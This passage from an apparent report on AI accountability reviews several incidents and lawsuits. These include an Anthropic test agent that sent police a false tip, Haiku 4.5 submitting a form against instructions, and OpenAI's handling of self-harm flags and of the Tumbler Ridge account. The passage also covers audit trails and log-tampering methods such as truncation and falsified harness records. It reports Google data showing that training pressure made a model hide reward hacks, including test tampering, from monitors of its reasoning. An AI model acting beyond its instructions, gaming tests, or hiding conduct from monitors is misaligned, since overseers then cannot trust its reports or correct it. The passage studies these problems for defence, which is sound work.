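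Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes the tip as one of several cases, all of which the company said had minimal effects in the real world. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to stop before the final submission of a form but submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page. A clearer instruction would have helped in Philadelphia, but a clear instruction did not stop Haiku 4.5. A gate on the submit button would have worked in both cases.

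Anthropic stopped the test that produced the tip and added a validation step for future tests. It also turned off internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This is a blunt measure, but it does not depend on anyone noticing a problem. The police filter had caught the tip, which kept the harm small, although officials did not explain why the filter caught it. If it had missed the tip, detectives could have spent up to 81 days on an invented lead before hearing from Anthropic.

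### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September, and his parents say that by March he was spending nearly four hours a day on it. In August 2025 they sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, in a San Francisco court. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025), published the day they filed, summarizes their claims.

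Adam's parents allege that OpenAI's software detected the danger for months and that no action followed. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, filed by their law firm, Edelson PC, OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image as it arrived. It flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, of which 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory feature had also stored Adam's age. The parents say that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although the company's software refuses requests for copyrighted lyrics and blocks some kinds of images. These are allegations in a lawsuit, not findings.

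If the figures are right, the software flagged messages as they came in, and the danger grew over several months, so even a weekly review would have met the timing condition. The warnings failed because the flags did not trigger any action. The parents allege that OpenAI chose not to use its ability to end or redirect conversations about self-harm, and that from May 2024 it instructed the model to stay in such conversations and not change the subject. Under those rules, a more accurate detector would have made no difference.

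A flag of this kind measures what a message is about, not how much danger its writer is in. Messages from a pupil writing an essay on suicide prevention might well be flagged with scores above 90%. OpenAI could reasonably decline to act on a single flag, but the rising rate of flags from one account is much stronger evidence of danger.

The system seems to have judged each item alone. According to the complaint, the last image Adam uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk, even though months of earlier messages made its meaning plain. Content filters for agents have the same weakness, and keeping a running score for the whole history would help in both cases. On the complaint's figures, a rule that sent an account to a trained person after ten flags in one week would have been triggered some time between December and April. The rule would also pick up novelists and people who find it a relief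 to write about an old grief, so the reviewer would need training to distinguish them from users at risk.

OpenAI denies responsibility. In a court filing, it argued that Adam's own "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, which quotes the filing by way of NBC News. In its first public response, in August 2025, the company had acknowledged that its safeguards could fall short. It promised stronger safeguards for long conversations and easier access to emergency services, as reported by Arshad (2025) in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*.

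The misuse defence is about who caused the death. A jury could accept it and still wonder why a company would build software to score every message for self-harm but not have the scores trigger any action.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, over conversations about gun violence. People reviewed the flag and banned the account, but they did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

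The reviewers had to decide whether the account broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI closed the account for breaking its rules but did not refer it, because the company referred cases only when it saw "credible and imminent planning" and concluded that this one did not meet that standard. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave this explanation in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, 16 days after the shooting.

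According to Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, some employees disagreed at the time. They read the messages as a sign of possible real violence and urged OpenAI to alert the Canadian police. The people now suing the company allege that two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the authorities. If so, the failure was the decision not to alert the police, and better detection would not have helped.

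O'Leary wrote that the criteria have since become more flexible. Under the old threshold, a user had to reveal something close to a plan. The new criteria also cover a user who poses a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help with difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under these criteria if the company discovered it today.

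OpenAI had begun revising its criteria "several months" before the letter, which suggests that it started before the shooting. O'Leary mentions no effort to apply the new criteria to closed cases. If the company had done so, and if she is right that the account met them, it would have found a case to refer before the shooting. Reviewing old decisions under a new rule is one of the most useful ways to use a record. However, O'Leary judged the account knowing what the user went on to do, and it must have been harder to assess in June.

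Banning an account does not remove the danger its user may pose, and OpenAI's follow-up also failed. The company had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it discovered Van Rootselaar's second account only after her name became public, and then passed it to the police. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the court her use fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. These figures may help the company argue that no attack looked imminent. But they cover months after the June ban, so at least some of the messages must have come through an account that OpenAI had failed to connect with the one it closed.

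In the letter, OpenAI promised to set up a direct point of contact with Canadian police, better detect users who return after a ban, and regularly reassess the thresholds in its automated system. Three months later, Giansante noted that OpenAI had not yet explained how it would meet its goals.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in a federal court in California on 21 September 2026. The province alleges that the company's leaders rejected a staff recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. Survivors, families and the school district have sued too. The province's premier, David Eby, blamed 30 new suits filed that month on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

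By November, OpenAI was asking Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to dismiss 41 suits. It argues that the First Amendment right to free speech covers conversations with chatbots, that it had no duty to warn the police, and that ChatGPT falls outside the law on defective products because it is a changing online service. It also wants any trial to take place in British Columbia. According to Capriel (2026), in *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*, the province replied that the most important evidence, the chat logs and the company's internal review records, is in the United States. Corley is due to hear the dispute over location on 17 December.

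On 3 December a U.S. judge ordered the release of the chat logs with narrow redactions, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Outsiders will then be able to judge how clear the warning was. The internal review is more important than the logs for understanding the decision, because it should contain the staff recommendation and the reasons for rejecting it.

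### Ten thousand flags for ten threats

Unlike anyone reading those logs now, the reviewers in June 2025 did not know what would follow, and they were looking at one flagged account among many. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, ten of whom are planning violence, and a detector catches 99% of the real threats and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. That would be very good performance, but the detector would still flag about 10,000 harmless users.

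```
real threats flagged:            10 × 0.99  ≈ 10
innocent users flagged:   9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000
share of flags that are real:   10 / 10,010 ≈ 0.1%
```

As with the shop's tickets, false alarms outnumber real cases, here by about 1,000 to one. For half the flags to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall by a factor of 1,000, to about one in a million.

These figures are a strong argument against sending every flag to the police, but a weak one against having people review them. At ten minutes each, 10,000 flags take about 1,670 hours, roughly one person's working year. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users. At 500 million users, the same rates would require about 50 reviewers, which a company of its size can afford.

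It is difficult to decide how sure reviewers must be before they refer someone. Suppose strict reviewers refer 90% of the real threats and 1% of the innocent users they see, while looser reviewers refer 95% and 5%.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats referred | 8.9 | 9.4 |
| Innocent users referred | 100 | 500 |
| Innocent users per real threat | 11 | 53 |

The looser threshold catches about half a threat more on average, but it also gets 400 more innocent people reported to the police. Whether that is worth it depends on what a report does to them. A quiet check against existing records does little harm, but sending armed officers to the home of someone writing a crime novel could be a disaster.

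The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many users of a real chatbot are planning violence. The calculation probably overestimates the reviewers' accuracy, because they see the same text as the detector and will tend to make the same mistakes. If the detector flags a convincing piece of fiction, a human may find it convincing too. Better context, such as the user's earlier messages or a record of past bans, would help more than a second reading of the same message.

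### Whether the law should require a report

Companies currently choose their own point on this trade-off. Giansante, writing about Canada, wants the law to choose it for them. British Columbia has pressed for legal change too, and The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) covers its request to the federal government. The case for a duty to report rests on four premises:

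1. AI companies sometimes hold evidence of planned violence that nobody else has.
2. Telling the police gives a chance of preventing the violence that closing an account does not.
3. Companies that set their own thresholds, and pay no penalty for mistakes, will report too little.
4. The law already requires reports from others who come across such evidence in their work.

If all four hold, the law should set the threshold and penalise companies that ignore it.

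The Tumbler Ridge case only partly supports the claim that AI companies hold evidence nobody else has. In an essay for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, summarised by PYMNTS, Robert Diab notes that police and mental health professionals already knew a good deal about the shooter, including concerns about firearms. OpenAI had only the conversations. Diab concludes that the deeper failure may lie in mental health and crisis services. But the same facts can support a duty to report, because a referral would have combined what the police knew about the firearms with what the company knew about the violent conversations.

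The police would have had more than seven months to act on a report made in June 2025, but nobody can know what they would have done. A report did not prevent the killing that led to the Tarasoff case, the 1976 decision behind California psychotherapists' duty to protect people their patients threaten. A patient told a university therapist that he intended to kill a young woman. The therapist alerted the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go, and he later killed her. A report can help prevent harm only if the people who receive it respond effectively.

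Giansante argues that companies have an incentive to report too little. Reporting a user risks a complaint and bad publicity, while a company that doesn't report usually hears no more about it. OpenAI's conduct is mixed evidence for this. It loosened its criteria for reporting users without any law requiring it to, but it promised Canada a direct police contact only after eight people had died and ministers had summoned it to a meeting.

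Giansante notes that others already have a duty to report. Banks must flag transactions linked to money laundering or terrorist financing, and health professionals must report patients they believe to be a serious threat. OpenAI rejects the medical comparison. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that the company told the court it should not be held to the standard for psychotherapists. Unlike the company, a therapist has training and knows the patient. This objection is weaker against the comparison with banks, because a bank clerk has no clinical relationship with a customer either. But legislators created the banks' duty, and a judge may be unwilling to create a similar one for chatbots. Pointing to existing duties is therefore probably more useful in parliament than in Corley's courtroom.

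Diab's main reply is that chat is much harder to interpret than a bank transfer. People write violent fiction, vent, and ask hypothetical questions, and chatbots process enormous amounts of such language every day. Supporters of a duty can answer that nobody proposes to report raw flags, and that the law could first require human review and a stated standard of suspicion. This answers part of the objection, but the calculation above suggests that even with careful reviewers, most of the people referred would still be innocent.

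He adds that companies lack the personal and psychological context needed to judge whether a threat is credible. A company could pass on what it has and leave the police or a clinical team to supply that context, but the work would then fall to them. Even under the strict threshold, the police would have to look into about 109 reports to find the nine that matter, and a small-town force may not have the staff.

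The objection about over-reporting depends on how a law is designed. If a law fines companies for missed threats but not for false reports, they will report whenever they are in doubt. This would push every company towards the loose threshold in the table, or beyond it. Diab expects this to overwhelm police who are already short of resources and to make users distrust the tools. A law could reduce the pressure by also penalising careless reports, or by protecting companies that followed a reasonable procedure but got the answer wrong.

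Some people have proposed an independent digital safety commission that would review cases before the police do. Solomon and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly discussed a similar arrangement in which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations. Expert review would reduce the number of innocent people who come to police attention, but Diab argues that it would still depend on large-scale monitoring of private conversations.

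A more basic objection is that a duty to report regulates the wrong party. It makes companies monitor their users, when the law could instead regulate what the chatbot says to them. Much of the litigation is about the chatbot's behavior. Corley described ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems as a "central issue". In the Raine case, a report to the police would have been an odd remedy for a boy in distress, and his parents' complaint concentrates on how the model behaved and on OpenAI's failure to interrupt it.

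Supporters of a duty have two good answers to this objection. First, companies already scan conversations, as OpenAI's letter shows, so a duty would add rules to existing monitoring. Second, people who mean to kill would still sometimes use a perfectly behaved chatbot, and refusing to help them protects nobody if they already have a weapon. The objection does apply to smaller or privacy-minded companies that do little scanning today, because a broad duty would force them to start.

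A duty could also fail in the opposite direction if it applies only to threats a company knows about, because the easiest way to comply would be not to look for them. In another case, over an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI already argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

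A narrower duty would meet several of these objections. The law could apply only when a company's own reviewers judge a threat to be credible. The company would then have to refer the case to an outside expert body, or record who decided against it and why. This would require no new scanning and would keep the number of referrals low. The plaintiffs say that reviewers judged the threat from the June 2025 account to be credible and that their superiors overruled them, so the duty would have applied in that case. However, a company could avoid the duty by employing fewer reviewers or by discouraging them from recording such judgements. To prevent this, the law would also have to require a minimum level of review, which means deciding how closely companies must read their users' conversations.

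## What a record must contain to explain an event

Most logs have no place for human decisions, so a company can't use them to record who decided against a referral, or why. The three entries from the shop's support agent give times, tools and results, but not who allowed the agent to email invoices, or on what conditions.

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, argue that after a harm, organisations often cannot work out which version of a model was live, who approved its release or why someone changed it. The evidence is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. The paper proposes an audit trail that combines this evidence in one time-ordered record, starting long before customers use the model.

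### From training data to complaints

| Stage | Technical events | Human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Sources and licences of the data, filtering steps, training settings, test results | Approval of the training run, exceptions for particular data sources, the release decision |
| Choosing a base model | Name and version, where the organisation got it, licence limits | Who owns the project, which uses it allows and excludes |
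| Adaptation and testing | Dataset versions, training runs, prompts, tool definitions, what the tests covered | Who authorised release, for what purpose, with what exceptions |
| Deployment | Which version went live where and when, prompts, settings, safety filters | The decision to go live, limits on the rollout, who may change the system or undo a change |
| Operation | Amount of use, recurring checks, signs of drift, filter activity | Who examined an incident, what evidence they used, what they decided |

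A company that rents its model starts its records at the second row of the table and depends on its provider for the first. Ojewale and colleagues want it to version prompts and tool definitions as well as the model. This is sensible, because editing one line of a prompt can change an agent's behaviour even when the model stays the same.

The design has three layers. In the *capture* layer, small programs called emitters attach to the tools engineers already use and record events such as the end of a training run or a change to a setting. The *store* layer keeps these events in a file that programs can add to but not edit. A hash chain, which is a series of digital fingerprints, links each entry to the one before and exposes later changes. In the *use* layer, auditors check the chain, pull out the timeline of one model or deployment, compare two versions and export the evidence. The system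 can also log those exports to record who looked at what.

Every event has the same core fields. Suppose the head of customer service at the shop gives the support agent permission to email invoices:

| Field | Meaning | Value for this approval |
|---|---|---|
| event_id | Unique label of the entry | e-90412 |
| timestamp | When the event happened | 2 November 2026, 10:15 |
| system | Software that produced the entry | Approvals tool |
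| actor | Person or program that acted | Head of customer service |
| event_type | Kind of event | Approval |
| model_id | Model version concerned | support-model-7 |
| dataset_id | Dataset concerned | None |
| deployment_id | Live installation concerned | web-tickets |
| details | Whatever is specific to this kind of event | "May email invoices to the address on file, until 31 January" |
| prev_hash | Fingerprint of the previous entry | 5c1e… |
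| curr_hash | Fingerprint of this entry and the previous fingerprint together | a07b… |
| sig | Optional signature of the person or organisation writing | Shop's key |

The three identifiers in the middle link the entries in the record. An auditor who filters on "web-tickets" gets the approval, the model changes and the incidents for that installation in order. But the core has no field for a single run of an agent. The support agent's run number, 5512, would have to go under "details", where each team might write it differently. The framework is better suited to tracking a system over its lifetime than to tracking a single task. Ojewale and colleagues allow for this with *profiles*, sets of extra required fields for a particular sector. A profile for agents would need at least a run number and a step number.

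### Approvals and waivers

The capture layer has event types for three kinds of human decision. An *approval* authorises something, such as a dataset or a wider rollout. A *risk waiver* lets someone depart from a standard control for a limited time or purpose. An *attestation* is a formal statement, for example that testing is complete. Each record must identify the person responsible, their reasons, the models or deployments covered, any limits, and supporting documents such as a risk assessment.

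Keeping approvals in the same record as the technical events lets an auditor compare their order and scope. For example, the head of customer service might allow an agent to send emails only to the address on file, and only until 31 January. If the log shows an email to a different address, or one sent on 3 February, the agent acted outside its permission, even if every tool call ended with "status=ok". If the approval were in someone's inbox and the calls in a server log, an investigator would first have to find the approval and then work out which version of the agent it referred to.

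If a company also records which criterion it applied each time it decides not to refer an account, it can search those decisions later. When the criterion changes, as OpenAI's did, the company can find the cases to reopen with one query.

A program can also act on the combined record. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a profile for high-risk uses that requires an approval before any event marking a completed deployment. As with tool calls, the program can stop an unapproved release only if it checks for approval before deployment.

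However, requiring people to fill in a field doesn't ensure that they write anything useful. "Low risk, approved" satisfies a form that asks for a rationale. The trail would still preserve the rationale and the name of the person who gave it, which may encourage people to write better ones. Ojewale and colleagues leave the question of whether audit trails change behaviour to future field experiments.

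### The mortgage assistant

One of the two invented scenarios concerns BankGPT, a chatbot that answers customers' mortgage questions. The bank takes a provider's model, trains it further on old customer service transcripts with a risk committee's approval, and releases it to some of its web and mobile users. Months later, a customer who followed the chatbot's guidance complains because the bank's underwriters judged the recommended mortgage unsuitable for the customer's income and risk profile.

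| Investigators' question | What the trail gives them |
|---|---|
| Which version was the customer using? | Deployment and rollout events |
| Which prompt and settings were active? | Configuration events |
| What data and tests lay behind that version? | Training and evaluation events |
| Who allowed it, and for which customers? | Approvals and waivers |
| What exactly did the assistant tell the customer? | A fingerprint or redacted summary, and a pointer to a fuller log |
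| Why did it recommend that mortgage? | Nothing direct |
| Who should compensate the customer? | Nothing direct |

The first four answers are useful because the bank would otherwise depend on staff remembering what they did months ago. To understand the advice itself, the bank still has to read its fuller logs and interview people. Ojewale and colleagues state that a trail can establish the order of events but not that one caused another.

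Suppose the trail shows that an engineer changed the prompt on a Monday and the customer got the advice on the Wednesday. The change might have caused the bad advice, or the assistant might have been giving it for months. To find out, the bank can rebuild both versions and put the customer's question to each of them 100 times. Say the old version recommends the unsuitable mortgage 4 times and the new one 31 times. The change then accounts for about 27 of every 31 bad recommendations:

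```
(31 − 4) / 31 ≈ 87%
```

This assumes the change only added bad recommendations and never prevented one. Even so, the bank now has a reasonable case that the change was to blame, and it needed both the audit trail and the experiment to make that case. Canale and Soulis scored their monitors with the same kind of replay.

The experiment works only if the bank can still obtain both versions. The trail records their names, but a provider may have withdrawn the older model. The bank also needs the customer's exact words. Ojewale and colleagues want trails to favour metadata over raw text, to protect privacy. The small Python library they built to demonstrate the idea records fingerprints of each request and response instead of the contents. The bank can use a fingerprint to confirm that a copy of the conversation is exact, but not to recover a conversation it has deleted. If the bank keeps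 the fuller log for 30 days and the complaint arrives after six months, the investigators will have the metadata but not the conversation.

### A simulation of missing logs

Lim (2026), in *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax*, tried to measure the harm such gaps cause. The paper simulates an imaginary national payments operator that uses an AI agent to sort disputed transactions. The simulation uses no language model. A program generates the cases, and scripted agents choose from mock actions such as recommending that the operator hold or release a payment, or passing the case to a person. One agent is honest but makes mistakes, one is careless, and one picks the failures that are hardest to notice when oversight is weak.

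Lim ran these agents under 20 combinations of access, which differed in how much the operator could log, inspect and control. The rest of the design multiplies out as follows:

```
20 access combinations × 10 safeguards × 3 agents
  × 3 alarm thresholds × 3 audit budgets × 5 random seeds
  = 27,000 conditions

27,000 conditions × 50 cases = 1,350,000 simulated cases
```

A failure counted as diagnosed if the evidence available under that combination was enough to reconstruct what had happened. Sorted by how completely the operator logged the agent's inputs and outputs, the averages were:

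| Input and output logs | Failures diagnosed | Rate of serious failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00% | 6.17% |
| Partial | 37.41% | 5.04% |
| Complete | 78.57% | 3.41% |

The zero depends on Lim's own rule for what counts as enough evidence. Lim therefore assumed that logs help with diagnosis, and the results show what follows from that assumption and the others in the simulation. Running 1.35 million cases removes almost all the random noise but adds no information about real payment operators. Lim accepts this and describes the exercise as a test of whether the concepts can be measured.

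The gain from partial to complete logs is also hard to interpret, because the 20 combinations are a selection and one of those with complete logs gives the operator every other kind of access too. Some of the gain may come from that other access. Lim's rule counts other evidence as well, such as a model version that the provider can't change without notice, which helps explain why complete logs did not bring the figure to 100%.

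The simulation shows a plausible situation in which an operator with no record of a system's inputs and outputs can detect a failure but not explain it. Researchers could get a better estimate from real incidents by taking cases that investigators have already solved, removing parts of the logs, and asking a new team to solve them again. Until someone does that, 37% and 79% shouldn't be quoted as the value of logging in any actual company.

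### Records that other organisations hold

The shop can log its own tools, but its provider holds the model's records and may be reluctant to share them because they could reveal trade secrets or other customers' data. Ojewale and colleagues propose *signed pointers* to these records. The provider publishes a signed reference that gives the address of its store, the log and the event, and a few fields that are harmless to disclose, such as the model version, fingerprints of the files and a general statement about testing. The shop then adds the pointer to its own audit trail.

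After an incident, an auditor can confirm that the shop's entry refers to a genuine entry at the provider and that nobody has altered it, without reading the contents. Another suggested option, for longer supply chains, is a shared ledger run by a neutral party. A signature shows who made a statement and that the wording hasn't changed, but not that the statement is true. If a provider signs a false claim that its tests were thorough, the record will preserve that claim, though the provider will find it harder to deny having made it.

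Tallam starts from the same difficulty, that an investigator rarely gets every record, and builds it into her distinction between a log line and an audit record. A log line is whatever a programmer chose to write out, with no promise about its wording or completeness. An audit record is evidence for someone who may arrive years later with access to only part of the system. Tallam asks four things of it:

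- It has a *fixed structure*, with the same fields in every record.
- It is *complete*, because the component that makes each decision also produces the record of it.
- It is *tamper-evident*, because that component signs it.
- It remains *usable under partial information*, so that an investigator with some of the records can still draw sound conclusions.

For the email with the invoices, which the shop's policy engine held for approval, Tallam's record would contain the whole chain of delegation from the customer service team to the agent, with the permissions passed on at each link. It would also contain the decision to hold the email and the rules behind it, so an auditor could rerun the decision from the record, as with Kaptein and colleagues' policy function.

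The record would also contain a separate report from each system that had to carry out the decision. Without the mail server's report, the log would show "hold" whether the server had held the email or sent it anyway. These reports cover the action link in the earlier chain from event to prevention, which ordinary logs often leave out. The record would also include identifiers linking it to the ticket, the earlier query and any later steps, which would fill the gap in the core schema.

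Completeness has the same limit as an enforced check, since an action that bypasses the engine leaves no record.

The requirement about partial information is the most demanding. Tallam defines a reconstruction as the set of everything the agent could have done given the available records, and requires that this set always include what the agent actually did. Suppose the record of the shop's database query is gone, but the record of the email survives. The email's record points back to the query, so the investigator knows that a query happened and that its record is missing. The surviving record also lists the agent's permissions. If those covered names and invoices but not card numbers, the investigator can rule out a leak of card numbers from that query without knowing what it returned. The shop could use that conclusion immediately when deciding which customers to warn.

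Tallam tested a reconstruction program on 1,000 artificial workflows and reports that it never left out an action that had occurred. A program that simply listed everything the agent had permission to do would also pass this test, so an investigator also needs the set of possible actions to be narrow. The paper is confusing on this point because its definition has the set narrowing as more records become available, but its summary of the test reports that the set never shrank. Both can be true only if the extra records changed nothing, so the test is weak support for the claim that more evidence gives a more precise conclusion.

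### Whether to log the model's reasoning

None of these fields contains the model's reasons. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and storing this text can help investigators. In the earlier case of the deleted file, reasoning that cites an instruction in a retrieved document would quickly point investigators to an attacker rather than the user. However, the written reasoning may not fully explain why the model acted.

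AI companies find a model's written reasoning useful. Google counts monitoring it among its most effective techniques, according to *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of the company's safety report by the blogger thezvi. In a 2026 study of how far models can control their written reasoning, OpenAI described it as generally easy to interpret and monitor at present, but warned that this may not last. The written reasoning may also differ from the process that led to the action, as Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) pointed out.

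Google later measured how quickly the gap can widen in a training run where the training process had access to the model's written reasoning and so could put direct pressure on it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of shortcuts (ways of getting a good score without doing the task properly, such as tampering with the test) that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. Words associated with such cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%.

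If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Not mentioned in the reasoning | 11.2 | 45.9 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 |

The model was cheating more often, but a reviewer who counted admissions would have found about 10% fewer and concluded that it was improving. A reviewer who searched for suspicious words would have come away with an even more favorable impression.

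This was one small run, and it did not produce a released model. The pressure on the reasoning seems to have caused the change, because mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process.

OpenAI's experience was milder. In May 2026 it reported that, during reinforcement learning (RL, or training by reward), it had accidentally graded the written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), of several models it had already released, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss in how well the reasoning could reveal misbehaviour, but could not exclude effects that are harder to measure. An outside reviewer judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry the incident would otherwise have caused (Redwood Research, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*).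 The two results are compatible if the damage depends on how strong the pressure was. OpenAI expects that enough pressure of this kind would make the reasoning less revealing.

Undetected capabilities are a risk, as are training accidents. Cheng points out that an older Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, turned out to be unusually good at controlling the content of its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test for it did not yet exist. Anyone who had kept that model's reasoning as evidence would have had to reassess it later.

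For someone reading a log, an admission is therefore much stronger evidence than silence. Suppose one run in ten involves a shortcut, and the model never admits to one it did not take. Google's figures then give the chance that a run with clean reasoning contains a shortcut anyway:

```
start of training:  0.1 × 0.112 / (0.1 × 0.112 + 0.9) ≈ 1.2%
end of training:    0.1 × 0.364 / (0.1 × 0.364 + 0.9) ≈ 3.9%
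```

Clean reasoning is still mildly reassuring at the end of training, since the chance was 10% before the reviewer looked. But it is only about a third as reassuring as it was earlier, and the log doesn't show the change.

The record should therefore include the reasoning, in a separate field labeled as the model's account. The entry also needs the model version, because the account's reliability varies between versions, and a signed statement from the provider about whether the reasoning was ever graded during training. Ojewale and colleagues' attestations and pointers would suit that purpose well. The shop should never keep the reasoning in place of the inputs. If the agent writes that the customer asked for the invoices to go to a new address, a reviewer who still has the ticket can check whether the customer did.

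## How to tell whether a record has been altered or is incomplete

Checking the agent's account against the ticket works only if nobody has changed the ticket. Saltzer and Schroeder had doubts about compromise recording on computers, but cryptographers have since found efficient ways to detect most changes to a stored log. Events that were never logged are much harder to detect, and agents can leave such gaps without anyone intending it.

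### Hashes and hash chains

A *cryptographic hash function* turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice for logs, produces 64 characters. The same input always gives the same output, and any change to the input gives a completely different one. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24d, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8d. Nobody has published a practical way to calculate a SHA-256 input from its output, or to find two inputs with the same output. The "fingerprints" among the core fields of an audit trail are cryptographic hashes.

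If the shop simply stored a hash beside each log entry, someone could edit an entry and replace its hash too. A *hash chain* makes each hash depend on the previous one:

```
h_i = SHA-256(event_i + h_{i−1})
```

Here event_i is the text of entry i, and the plus sign means joining two pieces of text end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so Ojewale and colleagues' library uses the word "GENESIS" instead.

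Suppose the support agent's log has a fourth entry, in which the agent closes the ticket. After a complaint, someone edits entry 2 so that the query seems to have fetched only the customer's name, not the invoices. An auditor then recomputes the chain from the start. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Hash in the log | Hash the auditor computes |
|---|---|---|
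| 1. Read ticket | 8d2f | 8d2f |
| 2. Query accounts (edited) | 41c7 | c6e8 |
| 3. Send email | e09a | 5b13 |
| 4. Close ticket | 73b5 | 90fa |

After an edit to entry 2, verification fails at that entry. The hashes of entries 3 and 4 no longer match either, although those entries were not edited, because each hash depends on the one before it. To hide the edit, the editor has to replace every hash from entry 2 to the end.

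### What a chain misses

That is easy for anyone who can write to the whole file. The editor copies the right-hand column over the middle one, and the log passes verification again. Even with a million entries, this would take seconds. The only remaining trace is that the last hash is now 90fa instead of 73b5, and only someone who kept a copy of the old value would notice.

Deleting the end of the log is even easier. If someone removes entries 3 and 4, the first two still verify, because nothing in entry 2 refers to what came next. The log now shows an agent that read a ticket and looked up an account, but no email. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008), Ma and Tsudik called this a *truncation attack* and considered it realistic because an intruder wants to remove the most recent entries, which record the break-in.

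Ojewale and colleagues write that auditors can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has "altered or truncated" the trail. This works if the auditor already knows the last hash, but the chain alone is not enough. The checking function in their library takes only the log file as input, so it would pass the two-entry version. It reports how many entries it checked, which would help an auditor who knew how many to expect. The paper also suggests registering the log with an outside timestamping service, which would let auditors confirm that nobody had altered or truncated the trail up to the latest registration.

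Two tests in 2026 measured how often a bare chain exposes a deleted record. Tallam deleted one record at a random position in each of 2,000 trials. The chain exposed 88.2% of the deletions, and every one it missed was of the last record. That miss rate implies logs of only eight or nine records, so the figure reflects their length more than the method. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries, and the chain exposed all but the deletion of the last entry. An attacker doesn't choose positions at random, and a bare chain would catch nothing if the attacker always cut off the end.

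A hash chain also verifies when the logging program itself writes a false record. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on a coding agent's *harness*, the program that runs the agent's tool calls and records them. They added a hash chain to the harness's record, then made the harness falsify it. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

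### Signatures, published hashes and locked storage

Signatures can stop someone from altering a record and recomputing the hash chain unnoticed. The logging system signs entries with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. Someone without the secret key can still calculate new hashes but can't sign them. This works only if the person or program altering the record can't get the secret key, and an agent that can run code may be able to read a key stored on its own machine. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a design that keeps the keys and the audit chain on a different machine from the agent.

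An intruder might still take over the logging machine and its key. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a way to detect changes to entries written before the break-in. After each entry, the machine hashes its key to get the next one and destroys the old one. An intruder who arrives after entry 4 finds only key 5 and can't use it to recover keys 1 to 4. A separate, trusted machine has the first key, so it can derive the others and check every entry.

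Schneier and Kelsey also point out that no such scheme can stop an intruder from making the machine write whatever they want after the break-in. Cryptography can reveal a deletion but not prevent it. They add that a machine with a constant, reliable connection to a trusted one should send each entry there immediately. Most companies running agents today have such a connection, so sending entries this way is probably the best first step for the shop.

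Ma and Tsudik found that, under the 1998 scheme, an intruder could delete entries from the end of a log undetected while it was still on the compromised machine. Their remedy merges each new signature into one combined signature and erases the individual ones. To cut the log back to two entries, the intruder would need the combined signature from just after entry 2, which no longer exists. A failed check, however, does not show which entry is at fault.

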